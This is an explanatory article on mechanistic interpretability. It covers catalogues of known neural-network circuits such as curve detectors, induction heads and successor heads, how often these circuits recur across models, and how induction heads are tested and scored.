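# Using catalogues of known circuits to interpret unfamiliar neural networks

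## What is a catalogue of known circuits, and what does it mean to use one as a prior?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to recover the steps a trained neural network takes between input and output from the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Since 2020 they have described small mechanisms that appear in more than one network, such as neurons that respond to curved edges in photographs, or "induction heads", the parts of language models that continue a phrase which has occurred before. The published descriptions, together with the tests for recognising each mechanism, amount to a catalogue that researchers can start from when they study an unfamiliar model. How far to trust the resulting interpretation is less settled than the routine use of names like "induction head" suggests.

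### The parts of a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new list. In the simplest design, each number in the new list is the activation of one neuron. The neuron computes it by multiplying the incoming numbers by weights, adding the results and applying a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network's outputs are good enough. Engineers don't choose what individual neurons do, so anyone who wants to know has to find out after training.

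A feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to. Neurons and features often don't correspond one to one. The OpenAI essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore also look for features in directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A common explanation for this mismatch is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting these combinations overlap. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, note that some features may not match any concept a person would recognise. A catalogue written by people will mostly contain features that people can recognise.

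Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Every layer reads this list and adds to its values. Feed-forward layers, which consist of neurons, process each position separately. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head performs two separable operations. One group of weights determines which earlier positions the head attends to, and another determines what it takes from them and writes at the current position. Two heads can therefore attend to the same positions but write different information.

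A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues used features as the components, while researchers studying language models usually use whole attention heads, which are coarser units. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of that ability to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

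Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but later layers may depend on its usual average output, so zeroing it can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the test. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name belonged in a given place while removing the information about which name had occurred twice.

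Activation patching reruns a model on one prompt with a single component's activation taken from its run on another. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one prompt that asks for the capital of France and yields "Paris", and another that asks for the capital of Italy and yields "Rome". If inserting an activation from the Italian run into the French one stops the model from answering "Paris", the component was necessary for that answer. If inserting an activation from the French run into the Italian one makes the model answer "Paris", the component is to some degree sufficient for it. Both methods are experiments, unlike looking at where a head attends.

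### From three speculative claims to a periodic table

The idea of a catalogue goes back to a 2020 essay in which Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits that people can study and understand. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They cited as a precedent three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

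"Zoom In" expresses fair confidence in its claims about features and circuits, which draw on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1. It calls its evidence for universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, "anecdotal". That evidence consists of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (neurons that respond where fine texture meets a smooth area) found in four image classifiers of different design, plus a couple of simple features that recur in models trained on pictures of places instead of objects. According to the paper, better evidence would have to show that the *same* features recur and not merely correlated ones, since a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies fire on many of the same photographs. For circuits, it would have to show the same pattern of weights between those features in each model.

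Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers observe and catalogue across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared this second case to anatomy in a world where every species had unrelated organs, and few people would study anything beyond humans and a couple of domestic animals. They also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and others do not.

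The same team produced a first catalogue that year, for part of one model. They sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families, including edge filters, colour-contrast detectors, lines, curves, small circles, fur and object boundaries, and released the sorting as data files. They again took Mendeleev as their model, because his table ordered the elements before anyone had a theory to explain the order. They suspected that some families were real, but acknowledged that others were categories of convenience and that a fair number of neurons in the later layers fitted nowhere. The amount of evidence behind a name in the catalogue varied widely from the start, because they had studied some neurons closely enough to fill whole articles and many others for only a few minutes.

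Four years later, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. If universality is largely true, they argued, it might be possible to develop a periodic table of circuits that software consults automatically whenever someone interprets a new model. But if circuits differ completely from model to model, slow manual work on their details makes little sense, and the effort should go into automated methods that scale. They also pointed out that "universal" can mean that two networks give the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, hold the same information, or contain individual components that specialise in the same way. A table of components needs the last of these, and they found that few neurons recur across training runs.

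### What an entry contains

No single official catalogue exists, and the entries are scattered across research papers, surveys and software. Rai and colleagues list seven circuits from seven papers, warn that the list is incomplete, and name the known types of attention head in a separate passage. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists known attention heads in an appendix on related work. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests for labelling neurons, for example by whether a neuron responds to tokens in capitals or to tokens that contain a digit.

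The first entries for language models were previous-token heads and induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) supplied the behavioural test that now usually defines an induction head. Name-mover heads come from the Mary-and-John circuit. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) added heads that map an item in an ordered series to the next one. Each entry has a signature, a measurable behaviour that others can use to recognise the component.

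| Entry | Signature | Model | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detector | Neuron fires for curved lines and boundaries at one orientation; others in its family cover the remaining orientations | InceptionV1 | Olah and colleagues |
| High-low frequency detector | Neuron fires when one side of its field has fine detail and the other side is smooth | InceptionV1 | Olah and colleagues |
| Previous-token head | Attends mainly to the token just before the current one | Two-layer, attention-only transformer | Elhage and colleagues |
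| Induction head | On repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token last time and raises its score | Two-layer, attention-only transformer | Elhage and colleagues; test by Olsson and colleagues |
| Successor head | For more than half of a set of numbers, days, months and letters, raises the next item above every other item in its series | Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models; closest study in Pythia-1.4B | Gould and colleagues |
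| Name-mover head | At the end of the sentence, attends to an earlier name and raises that name's score | GPT-2 small | Wang and colleagues |

The third column lists the model studied in the description that later researchers cite. Someone may well have noticed the same kind of head earlier, especially one as simple as the previous-token head.

A signature is a small part of what the original researchers knew. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Four concern what the neurons respond to: images optimised to excite them contain curves, the photographs that excite them most contain curves, artificial curves also excite them, and the response shifts from one neuron in the family to the next as a picture is rotated. The fifth is that the incoming weights show a method for detecting curves. The sixth is that later neurons for circles and spirals use the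 curve detectors as one would expect. For the seventh, they set all the weights by hand, following their own understanding, and got a detector that behaved much like the original. They also listed similar neurons to exclude, such as those for spirals or sharp corners. Even so, they left open the possibility that some rare, quite different stimulus might excite the neurons.

Few other catalogue entries have such broad support. When someone scans a new model for a known component, they usually check only for its signature, because that is easy to measure. The weight readings and hand-built copies are still evidence about InceptionV1, not about the new model.

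### The catalogue as a prior

A prior is how probable someone considers a hypothesis about a model before examining that model. For example, a researcher who knows the literature would think a new transformer very likely to contain induction heads and unlikely to contain a head that ranks surnames by length. Test results then change these probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Researchers without a catalogue also have priors, but theirs are harder to inspect.

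People use the catalogue for three different purposes, and a mistake costs more in some than in others.

The most modest use of a catalogue is deciding where to look first. Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and examining every connection between them takes a great deal of computation. Running repeated random tokens through the model and noting which heads respond is quick, and if the expected head is missing, the researcher has lost only some time. A less obvious risk is that a researcher who starts by looking for familiar circuits may stop there and miss unfamiliar ones.

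Labelling a component goes further, because it is a claim about the new model that can be false. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied circuits for copying in the Pythia models, a family of language models of graded sizes, and assigned roles to heads by checking whether their attention passed a threshold. It then tested whether induction heads were over-represented among the heads that the circuits shared across different kinds of input. With heads labelled as induction heads, the effect appeared in the three largest models. When heads were classified by a somewhat different criterion, attention from the point of prediction to the answer token, it appeared in every model above 70 million parameters. Both criteria are reasonable readings of the same catalogue entry, so which heads count as induction heads depends partly on the criterion chosen.

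The most ambitious use of a catalogue is to explain a behaviour by claiming that the model does it *because* it has a particular component. Someone who accepts this explanation may edit the component to change the behaviour, or conclude that the behaviour is harmless and stop investigating.

### Three claims in one match

Suppose a new language model reads a long email with an unusual, multi-token surname near the top, and later completes the surname correctly from its first syllable. A researcher with the catalogue in mind will say that an induction head did it, a statement that contains three claims.

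The signature claim is that the new model contains a component with the documented signature. Olsson and colleagues made this easy to check for induction heads, which they define by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it makes that token more likely as the next output. The tokens have to be random, since in ordinary prose a head might score well merely because certain words tend to follow each other. Olsson and colleagues defined the head by its behaviour because analysing weights becomes much more complicated in large models with feed-forward layers. If a head in the new model passes the test, the signature claim holds.

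The mechanism claim is that the component produces its signature in the documented way, which for induction heads involves an earlier previous-token head that marks each token with the one before it. The test on random tokens cannot establish this, because different wiring can produce the same attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues noted that some transformers, depending on how they store each token's position, can also form induction heads using a second algorithm. To tell which algorithm a head uses, the researcher has to examine the weights that link the heads, or patch the connection between them and see whether the pattern breaks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports from an examination of the weights that heads with the induction pattern had stronger links to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. This is decent evidence that those heads as a group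 use the documented mechanism, but it does not establish that any particular head does.

The role claim is that the behaviour under study, here predicting the surname, depends on the component. A head can pass the random-token test and have exactly the documented wiring, yet contribute almost nothing to the prediction in this email because another head or a feed-forward layer already supplies the surname. To test the role claim, the researcher ablates the head, removing it while the model processes emails of this kind, and measures how far the surname's probability falls. Since almost any damage to a model worsens its predictions, the researcher also removes an equal number of randomly chosen heads as a matched-random control.

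Wang and colleagues found a case where the label "induction head" would have misled researchers. GPT-2 small's induction heads take part in the Mary-and-John task, and their output there serves mainly to signal that "John" has already occurred. Later heads use that signal to turn attention away from John, so the model answers "Mary". From the catalogue entry alone, a researcher would have expected the induction heads to push the model towards predicting the text that followed "John" the first time.

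A small drop in performance after ablating a component is weak evidence that the component was contributing little, because other components can compensate for its removal. When Wang and colleagues removed the name-mover heads, other heads that had previously contributed little began performing the same function.

Olsson and colleagues kept the three claims distinct. They defined induction heads by signature, then argued separately that the heads match the mechanism known from small models and that they drive in-context learning, a model's growing ability to predict a text as it processes more of it. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. The signature test is the same for all these models, but the evidence for the heads' role is weaker in the large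 ones.

The claims do not have to come in this order. Wang and colleagues began with the role, looking for heads whose output directly changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", and found a few in the last layers. They then examined where those heads attend and confirmed that they copy. For each name-mover head, the name it read was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. A researcher who uses the entry to interpret another model works in the opposite direction, starting with a head that copies names and guessing what it is for. Wang and colleagues' causal evidence comes from GPT-2 small, so the researcher has to collect it again for the new model. Even then, if ablating the head removed the surname in the email, that would show that the model needs the head but not how the head works.

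## How often do documented mechanisms turn up in other models?

We have to estimate the prior probability that a new model has a mechanism from how many earlier models researchers have searched for it and how many of those had it. Such counts exist for only a few mechanisms, and most are relevant only to the signature claim. The results range from about 1 per cent to every model examined, largely because the researchers counted different things.

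### Image classifiers and the mouse cortex

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers that date from 2012 to 2016. The same team later reported them in every vision model it had explored in detail, but those models were few and were not chosen at random.

The close testing of curve neurons was done in InceptionV1. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by eye, without seeing how strongly a curve neuron had responded to them. Most of the images that drew the strongest responses were ones he had labelled as curves, but the neuron also responded weakly to many images in which he saw none. Weighted by the strength of the response, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's activity. The team attributed the rest to misfires on noisy images and to labelling errors, since some of the images turned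 out to contain subtle curves. Photographs contain few clean curves, so the team also drew its own and varied their radius and orientation. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. The neuron responded to a wide range of radii but was sensitive to orientation, and tiny changes to a drawing could alter its response sharply.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, also tested the hand-built copy on drawn curves, and it responded approximately like the trained neurons across a range of radii and orientations. No such reconstruction supports the matches in the other three classifiers.

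High-low frequency detectors have had a more unusual test. According to Olah and colleagues, image classifiers use these neurons to find the boundary between an object and its background. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature in an animal's brain after it was first discovered in artificial networks would be very strong evidence for universality, and they mentioned these detectors as a candidate.

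Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, describe mouse neurons that come close. They recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex while awake mice looked at 5,100 photographs, then trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they used the network to synthesise 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible but that it predicted would all excite the neuron. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded at 75 per cent of the level that their single best image produced. The predicted level was 85 per cent.

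The images showed that many neurons had a two-part receptive field (the patch of the visual field that a neuron responds to). These neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part but responded to almost any crop of a particular texture in the other. In a random sample, 76.5 per cent of neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. Simulated versions of the two classical types of visual neuron showed almost no such preference. Ding and colleagues point out the parallel with high-low frequency detectors.

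The prediction did well, but the match is looser than it sounds. The comparison covers only which images the neurons prefer, and nobody has compared the wiring. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors are also one family among many, whereas the mouse preference is a tendency across most of the sampled cells. In a further test, run on the predictive network rather than on the mice, Ding and colleagues filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with striped patterns. Almost every modelled mouse neuron preferred an image with a boundary in it, but only 39.2 per cent preferred one where the stripes in the bird and background differed in fineness alone. Another 21.6 per cent preferred a difference in the direction of the stripes, and most of the others preferred both differences together. The study makes it more likely that any system trained on natural images will develop neurons sensitive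 to changes in fineness, but it has little bearing on attention heads.

### Neurons and learned features in language models

For language models, Gurnee and colleagues measured recurrence neuron by neuron. They took five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the others for the neuron whose activations correlated with it best over 100 million tokens of text. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best one will correlate to some extent by luck. They therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them, and subtracted the result. What remains is the excess correlation of neuron *i*:

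$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here *M* is the set of other models, ρ is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j* of model *m*, and ρ̄ is the same quantity for the random mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no principled threshold exists.

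In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 per cent. In Pythia-160M 1.26 per cent passed, and in GPT-2 small a surprising 4.16 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues arranged the most favourable conditions they could, and intended the result as a rough upper bound on what to expect when models differ in more than their starting weights.

The few neurons with a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them, at a similar depth. They fire rarely, and most have a clear interpretation, such as responding to a single letter or to any token that follows a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training, again in five GPT-2 models, and found that they appear early and grow in number. Over 80 per cent remain universal at later checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The 1 per cent figure is therefore unlikely to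 depend on exactly when training stopped.

Neurons may be the wrong thing to compare, since one neuron often mixes several features. Researchers try to separate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, but the dictionary depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared. Since the model was identical each time, all of the differences came from the autoencoders. If two different models had a 30 per cent overlap, it would therefore be hard to tell how much of the remainder reflected the models.

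The features that fail to reappear seem to matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that an independently trained autoencoder would contain a feature similar to a given one. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and responded mainly to rare surface forms of words. As a group, they covered the same region of the activations each time, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. A recurrence rate that weighted features by their effect would presumably be well above 30 per cent.

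*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead fits one dictionary to several models at once, using a pair of adapters for each model to translate its activations into a shared space and back. The dictionary has 32,768 features and was fitted to activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. It left 13 to 15 per cent of the variation in those models' activations unexplained, and about 11 per cent for OLMo, whose activations were not used to fit it. The result for OLMo suggests that these models, which are newer than GPT-2, have a good deal of structure in common. It does not show how often individual features recur, because the adapters align the models before the error is measured, and a dictionary can rebuild activations well even if some of its features mean different things in different models. The paper's example features also came from the group on which the models agreed most.

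### Attention heads

Researchers studying attention heads usually start from one documented type and look for at least one instance in each model. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested each head by passing single tokens from eight kinds of series, rather than running text, through the model's first feed-forward layer and the head's output weights, then checking which item scored highest.

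Gould and colleagues also have some evidence about the mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, the first feed-forward layer gives each token in a series features that depend on the last digit of its place in that series. For example, "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" share a feature, which the successor head turns into the feature for the next digit up. A simple classifier trained only on numerals identified the correct digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other series. Gould and colleagues observed similar number features in other models, so for successor heads slightly more than the signature appears to recur, though all of these models are now old.

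Induction is the best-documented case. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, looked for it without examining single heads. He gave Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL a sequence of 64 random tokens twice over, slightly weakened the model's internal representation of one token in the first copy, and measured which later positions changed. In the early layers, the change was largest where the same token recurred. In later layers, the peak moved one position earlier, where the model has to predict that token. This shift happened within a limited stretch of the second half of the network in Gemma and more smoothly in GPT-2-XL, while in Llama the peak moved back and forth several times before settling. In Gemma, feed-forward layers contributed almost as much to the signal as attention did. The induction response therefore recurred in all three models, but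 the experiment does not show that the two-head circuit from small models produces it in each.

More recent papers tend to assume that induction heads are present and count them. The counts depend heavily on a model's design. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with versions that include a dedicated copying component. The ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads, while the modified ones had 4 and were better at copying. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model with multi-head latent attention, in which each layer compresses the information its heads read into one shorter, shared list of numbers. Of its 192 heads, 5 were induction heads, all in layer 12, and previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5. The paper suggests that the compression forces induction heads into a single layer, but this is a hypothesis drawn from one model.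 It also scored the heads on short stories, which are a weaker test than random tokens.

Even on random tokens, the number of induction heads found depends on the researcher's threshold. *Copy-Paste Language Models* counts every head that gives, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also counts every head above 0.3, but adds heads scoring as low as 0.1 if they come before the point where the ranked scores level off. The difference matters a good deal when comparing numbers of induction heads, but little when checking whether a model has any.

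*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "universal" for heads that a model needs for many unrelated tasks, rather than for heads found in many models. Such heads turned up in all the Llama models tested and in two Qwen models, typically in the first or second layer and among the last heads of that layer. Their position within the layer is odd because the order of heads is arbitrary. Swapping two heads together with their weights leaves the output unchanged, so there is no obvious reason for separately trained models to match. Some of the models may descend from others, which could explain the match but would also mean that they count as fewer independent observations than their number suggests.

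Comparable counts are hard to find for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. Mamba, a language model design, has no attention heads to count, so researchers have to compare its features or algorithms with those of transformers.

### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether whole circuits recur. They studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. They tested the models on four simple tasks, including the Mary-and-John task and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They used an automated method to score every connection in the model by its estimated effect on the answer, then kept the smallest circuit that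 retained at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

The component types appeared after similar numbers of training tokens in models of very different sizes. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads, however, changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The main successor head lost its function near the end of training just as another head acquired it, and the model's performance on the task stayed about the same.

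To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured three steps of the Mary-and-John circuit separately: detecting the repeated name, steering the name movers away from it, and producing the answer. In the last step, "copy suppression" heads help the name movers by lowering the score of the repeated name. For each step, the researchers ablated the heads that should be responsible and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the step. In the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this ratio was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. It stayed stable after the circuit had formed, even while the heads carrying out the steps changed.

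The 160-million-parameter model, however, did not use one type of head that the larger models used to detect the repeated name. Copy suppression heads, which had worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small, helped in Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name.

This is the best evidence that more than a signature recurs, but it comes from a narrow sample. All Pythia models share their design and training data. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do and for which earlier work had suggested what to look for. They warn that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms.

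### Why the rates differ

Coarser units seem to recur across models more often than finer ones. Few neurons have a counterpart in another model, but nearly every transformer examined has induction heads, and the Mary-and-John algorithm persists while the heads that carry it out change. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude from such results that a claim about one numbered neuron is made at the wrong level of detail, because it describes an accident of one training run. They also cite some settings in which even the whole mechanism varies between training runs.

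Part of the pattern comes from what researchers measured. Gurnee and colleagues measured the share of all neurons in a model that had a counterpart in other models, whereas researchers studying heads checked whether a model has at least one head of a given type. Neurons also recur by that second standard, since 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium reappear in its sister models. None of the head studies above reports what share of all heads has a counterpart in another model, and that share might be low.

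The recurrence rate for arbitrary neurons is also too low an estimate for catalogue entries. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons that recur are mostly interpretable, and people write catalogue entries about things they can interpret. Nobody has measured how much more often catalogue entries recur.

Selective study and publication also raise the apparent rates. Biderman and colleagues note that most circuit studies cover a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Researchers typically don't know whether a circuit described in GPT-2 small exists in GPT-2 medium or in a second GPT-2 small trained from another seed. Recurrence rates are known only for mechanisms that somebody thought worth looking for elsewhere, and a failed search is probably less likely to be published. The near-perfect records of curve detectors and induction heads are therefore poor evidence that catalogue entries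 described only once will recur.

A new transformer of conventional design almost certainly has a head with the induction signature and probably has a successor head. It is much less likely to have a counterpart to a particular neuron from another model. The table gives the counts behind these expectations.

| What was compared | Models | Criterion of sameness | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
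| Curve detectors | AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 | Neurons respond to curves at particular orientations | Present in 4 of 4 | Olah and colleagues |
| Preference for finer detail on one side | Random sample of neurons in mouse visual cortex | Texture part of the receptive field prefers finer detail than the fixed part | 76.5% of neurons | Ding and colleagues |
| Single neurons | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, each across random seeds | Excess correlation above 0.5 | 4.16%, about 1.3% and 1.26% of neurons | Gurnee and colleagues |
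| Learned features | One layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with different seeds | Similar feature in both dictionaries | 30% of features | Paulo and Belrose |
| Shared dictionary of features | Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3; tested on OLMo | Variation left unexplained in a shared space | 13–15%; 11% on OLMo | *One Adapter Pair per Model* |
| Successor heads | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, 31 million to 12 billion parameters | Head promotes the next item for more than half of the test tokens | Found in all three families | Gould and colleagues |
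| Induction response | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2-XL | Effect of a weakened token moves to the position that predicts it | Present in 3 of 3, built up differently | Luick |
| Number of induction heads | 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without a copying component | Attention score above 0.3 on repeated random tokens | 4 with the component, 13–15 without | *Copy-Paste Language Models* |
| Mary-and-John algorithm | Pythia, 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Expected heads account for most of the effect at each step | Generally above 50%, last step above 70% | Tigges and colleagues |

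## What does a familiar attention pattern show about the mechanism behind it?

The catalogue entry for induction heads describes two heads in different layers that work together, but the usual test measures only the behaviour of the second.

### How the two heads work together

Suppose a transformer processes the sequence "lamp river seven moss lamp", in which each word is one token. If the sequence is repeating, the next token is "river".

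At every position *i*, the model keeps a list of numbers, *x*<sub>i</sub>. A head computes how much attention position *i* should give to each position *j* up to and including itself, then writes information from those positions into position *i*:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j$$

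The four matrices *W* are fixed once training ends. *W*<sub>Q</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> is the query of the current position, *W*<sub>K</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub> is the key of position *j*, and *d* is the length of both. The head compares the query with every key, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> form the query-key part of the head, which determines where it attends. *W*<sub>V</sub> and *W*<sub>O</sub> form the output-value part, which determines what it copies from there.

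One head of this kind cannot predict "river" by itself. It would have to attend to position 2 because of the token at position 1, but its score for position 2 depends only on what the model has stored at positions 2 and 5. An earlier component has to copy information about position 1 into position 2. This is why ordinary transformers with a single layer never develop induction heads.

In the documented circuit, a previous-token head in an earlier layer does this. At each position, it attends to the token just before and writes a record of that token into a separate part of the list, so the position still holds its own token.

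| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token | Does the record match the current token, "lamp"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none | No |
| 2 | river | lamp | Yes |
| 3 | seven | river | No |
| 4 | moss | seven | No |
| 5 (current) | lamp | moss | No |

The induction head forms its query from the current token, "lamp", and its keys from the records. Only position 2 has a matching record, so the head attends there. Position 1 gets little attention even though it contains "lamp", because the keys don't depend on the token itself. The output-value part uses the token at position 2, "river", rather than the record there. It raises the logit of "river", which is the score the model gives that token as a possible next token before converting all the scores to probabilities.

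Researchers call this link K-composition because the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's keys. Most of what they claim about an induction head's mechanism concerns this link.

### Scoring a head on random tokens

The definition that Olsson and colleagues introduced has two parts, prefix matching and copying, and each has its own score. For prefix matching, they took a block of 25 random tokens, repeated it four times, and averaged the attention that a head gave to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used a version with only two copies of the block, which is easier to write down. For a block of *L* tokens, the score is

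$$P = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} A_{L+i,\; i+1}$$

where *L* + *i* is the position of the *i*-th token in the second copy and *i* + 1 is the position just after its first occurrence.

With the block "lamp river seven moss", *L* is 4. The score averages the attention from position 5 to position 2, from 6 to 3, and from 7 to 4. If these three weights are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the head scores 0.7. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would have weights of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 and score about 0.17. Longer blocks lower this chance level. Chen and colleagues, who averaged over 100 sequences with blocks of 8 to 20 tokens, saw scores of around 0.1 early in training and treated a head as formed once its score reached 0.4 to 0.5.

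Prefix matching depends only on the query-key part of a head. To score copying, Olsson and colleagues ran the model on 25 random tokens and calculated how much the head's output directly changed the logit of each token in the sample. They subtracted the average change and set negative values to zero, which left only the increases. The score is based on the share of the total increase that goes to the attended token, *a*:

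$$C = \frac{\max(0,\; \ell_a - \bar{\ell})}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \ell_k - \bar{\ell})}$$

Here ℓ<sub>k</sub> is the change in the logit of token *k*, and ℓ̄ is the average change. If a head attends to "river" and raises the logit of "river" by 3 above the average, that of "moss" by 1 above the average and no others above it, the share is 0.75. Olsson and colleagues rescaled this share to run from −1, when the head raises only other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the token it attends to.

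### What random tokens leave open

Random tokens rule out heads that rely on common word sequences, and they also expose induction circuits that work only on certain tokens. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) warn in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* that when a synthetic training task always draws its repeated tokens from a small fixed set, a model can memorise the set and develop an induction circuit that only those tokens trigger. Such a circuit would fail on tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary.

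The test is weaker at excluding rules based on distance. In a block of 25 tokens that repeats exactly, the right place to attend is always 24 positions back, so a head that always attended 24 positions back would score well without comparing any tokens. Varying the length of the block, as Chen and colleagues did, lowers such a head's score.

The scores also can't distinguish a head that matches one preceding token from a head that matches several, because an exact repetition satisfies both rules. Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads that loosely match several preceding tokens. Neither score involves any other head, so neither tests for the link to a previous-token head.

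### What the original evidence established

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. The smaller ones had one to six layers, and some of these used attention alone, without feed-forward layers. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

In the small attention-only models, they could check the behavioural scores for copying and prefix matching against the weights. For copying, they examined the eigenvalues of the output-value part, which are positive when a head tends to raise the logit of the token it reads. For prefix matching, they multiplied together the weights through which earlier heads feed the induction head's keys, giving more influence to heads that attend to the preceding token. Both calculations agreed well with the scores, so the signature is a reliable sign of the mechanism in these models, but they could not do the same check in models with feed-forward layers.

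They also ran more than 50,000 ablations to measure how much the heads contribute to in-context learning, defined as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the small attention-only models, nearly all of the improvement appeared to come from induction heads, and removing most other heads increased it. This inference is fairly safe because the logits of these models are close to a simple sum of what each head contributes. That isn't true of models with feed-forward layers, so for small models of this kind, Olsson and colleagues claimed strong causal evidence only that induction heads contribute some of the improvement. In one of these models, removing a particular induction head increased in-context learning.

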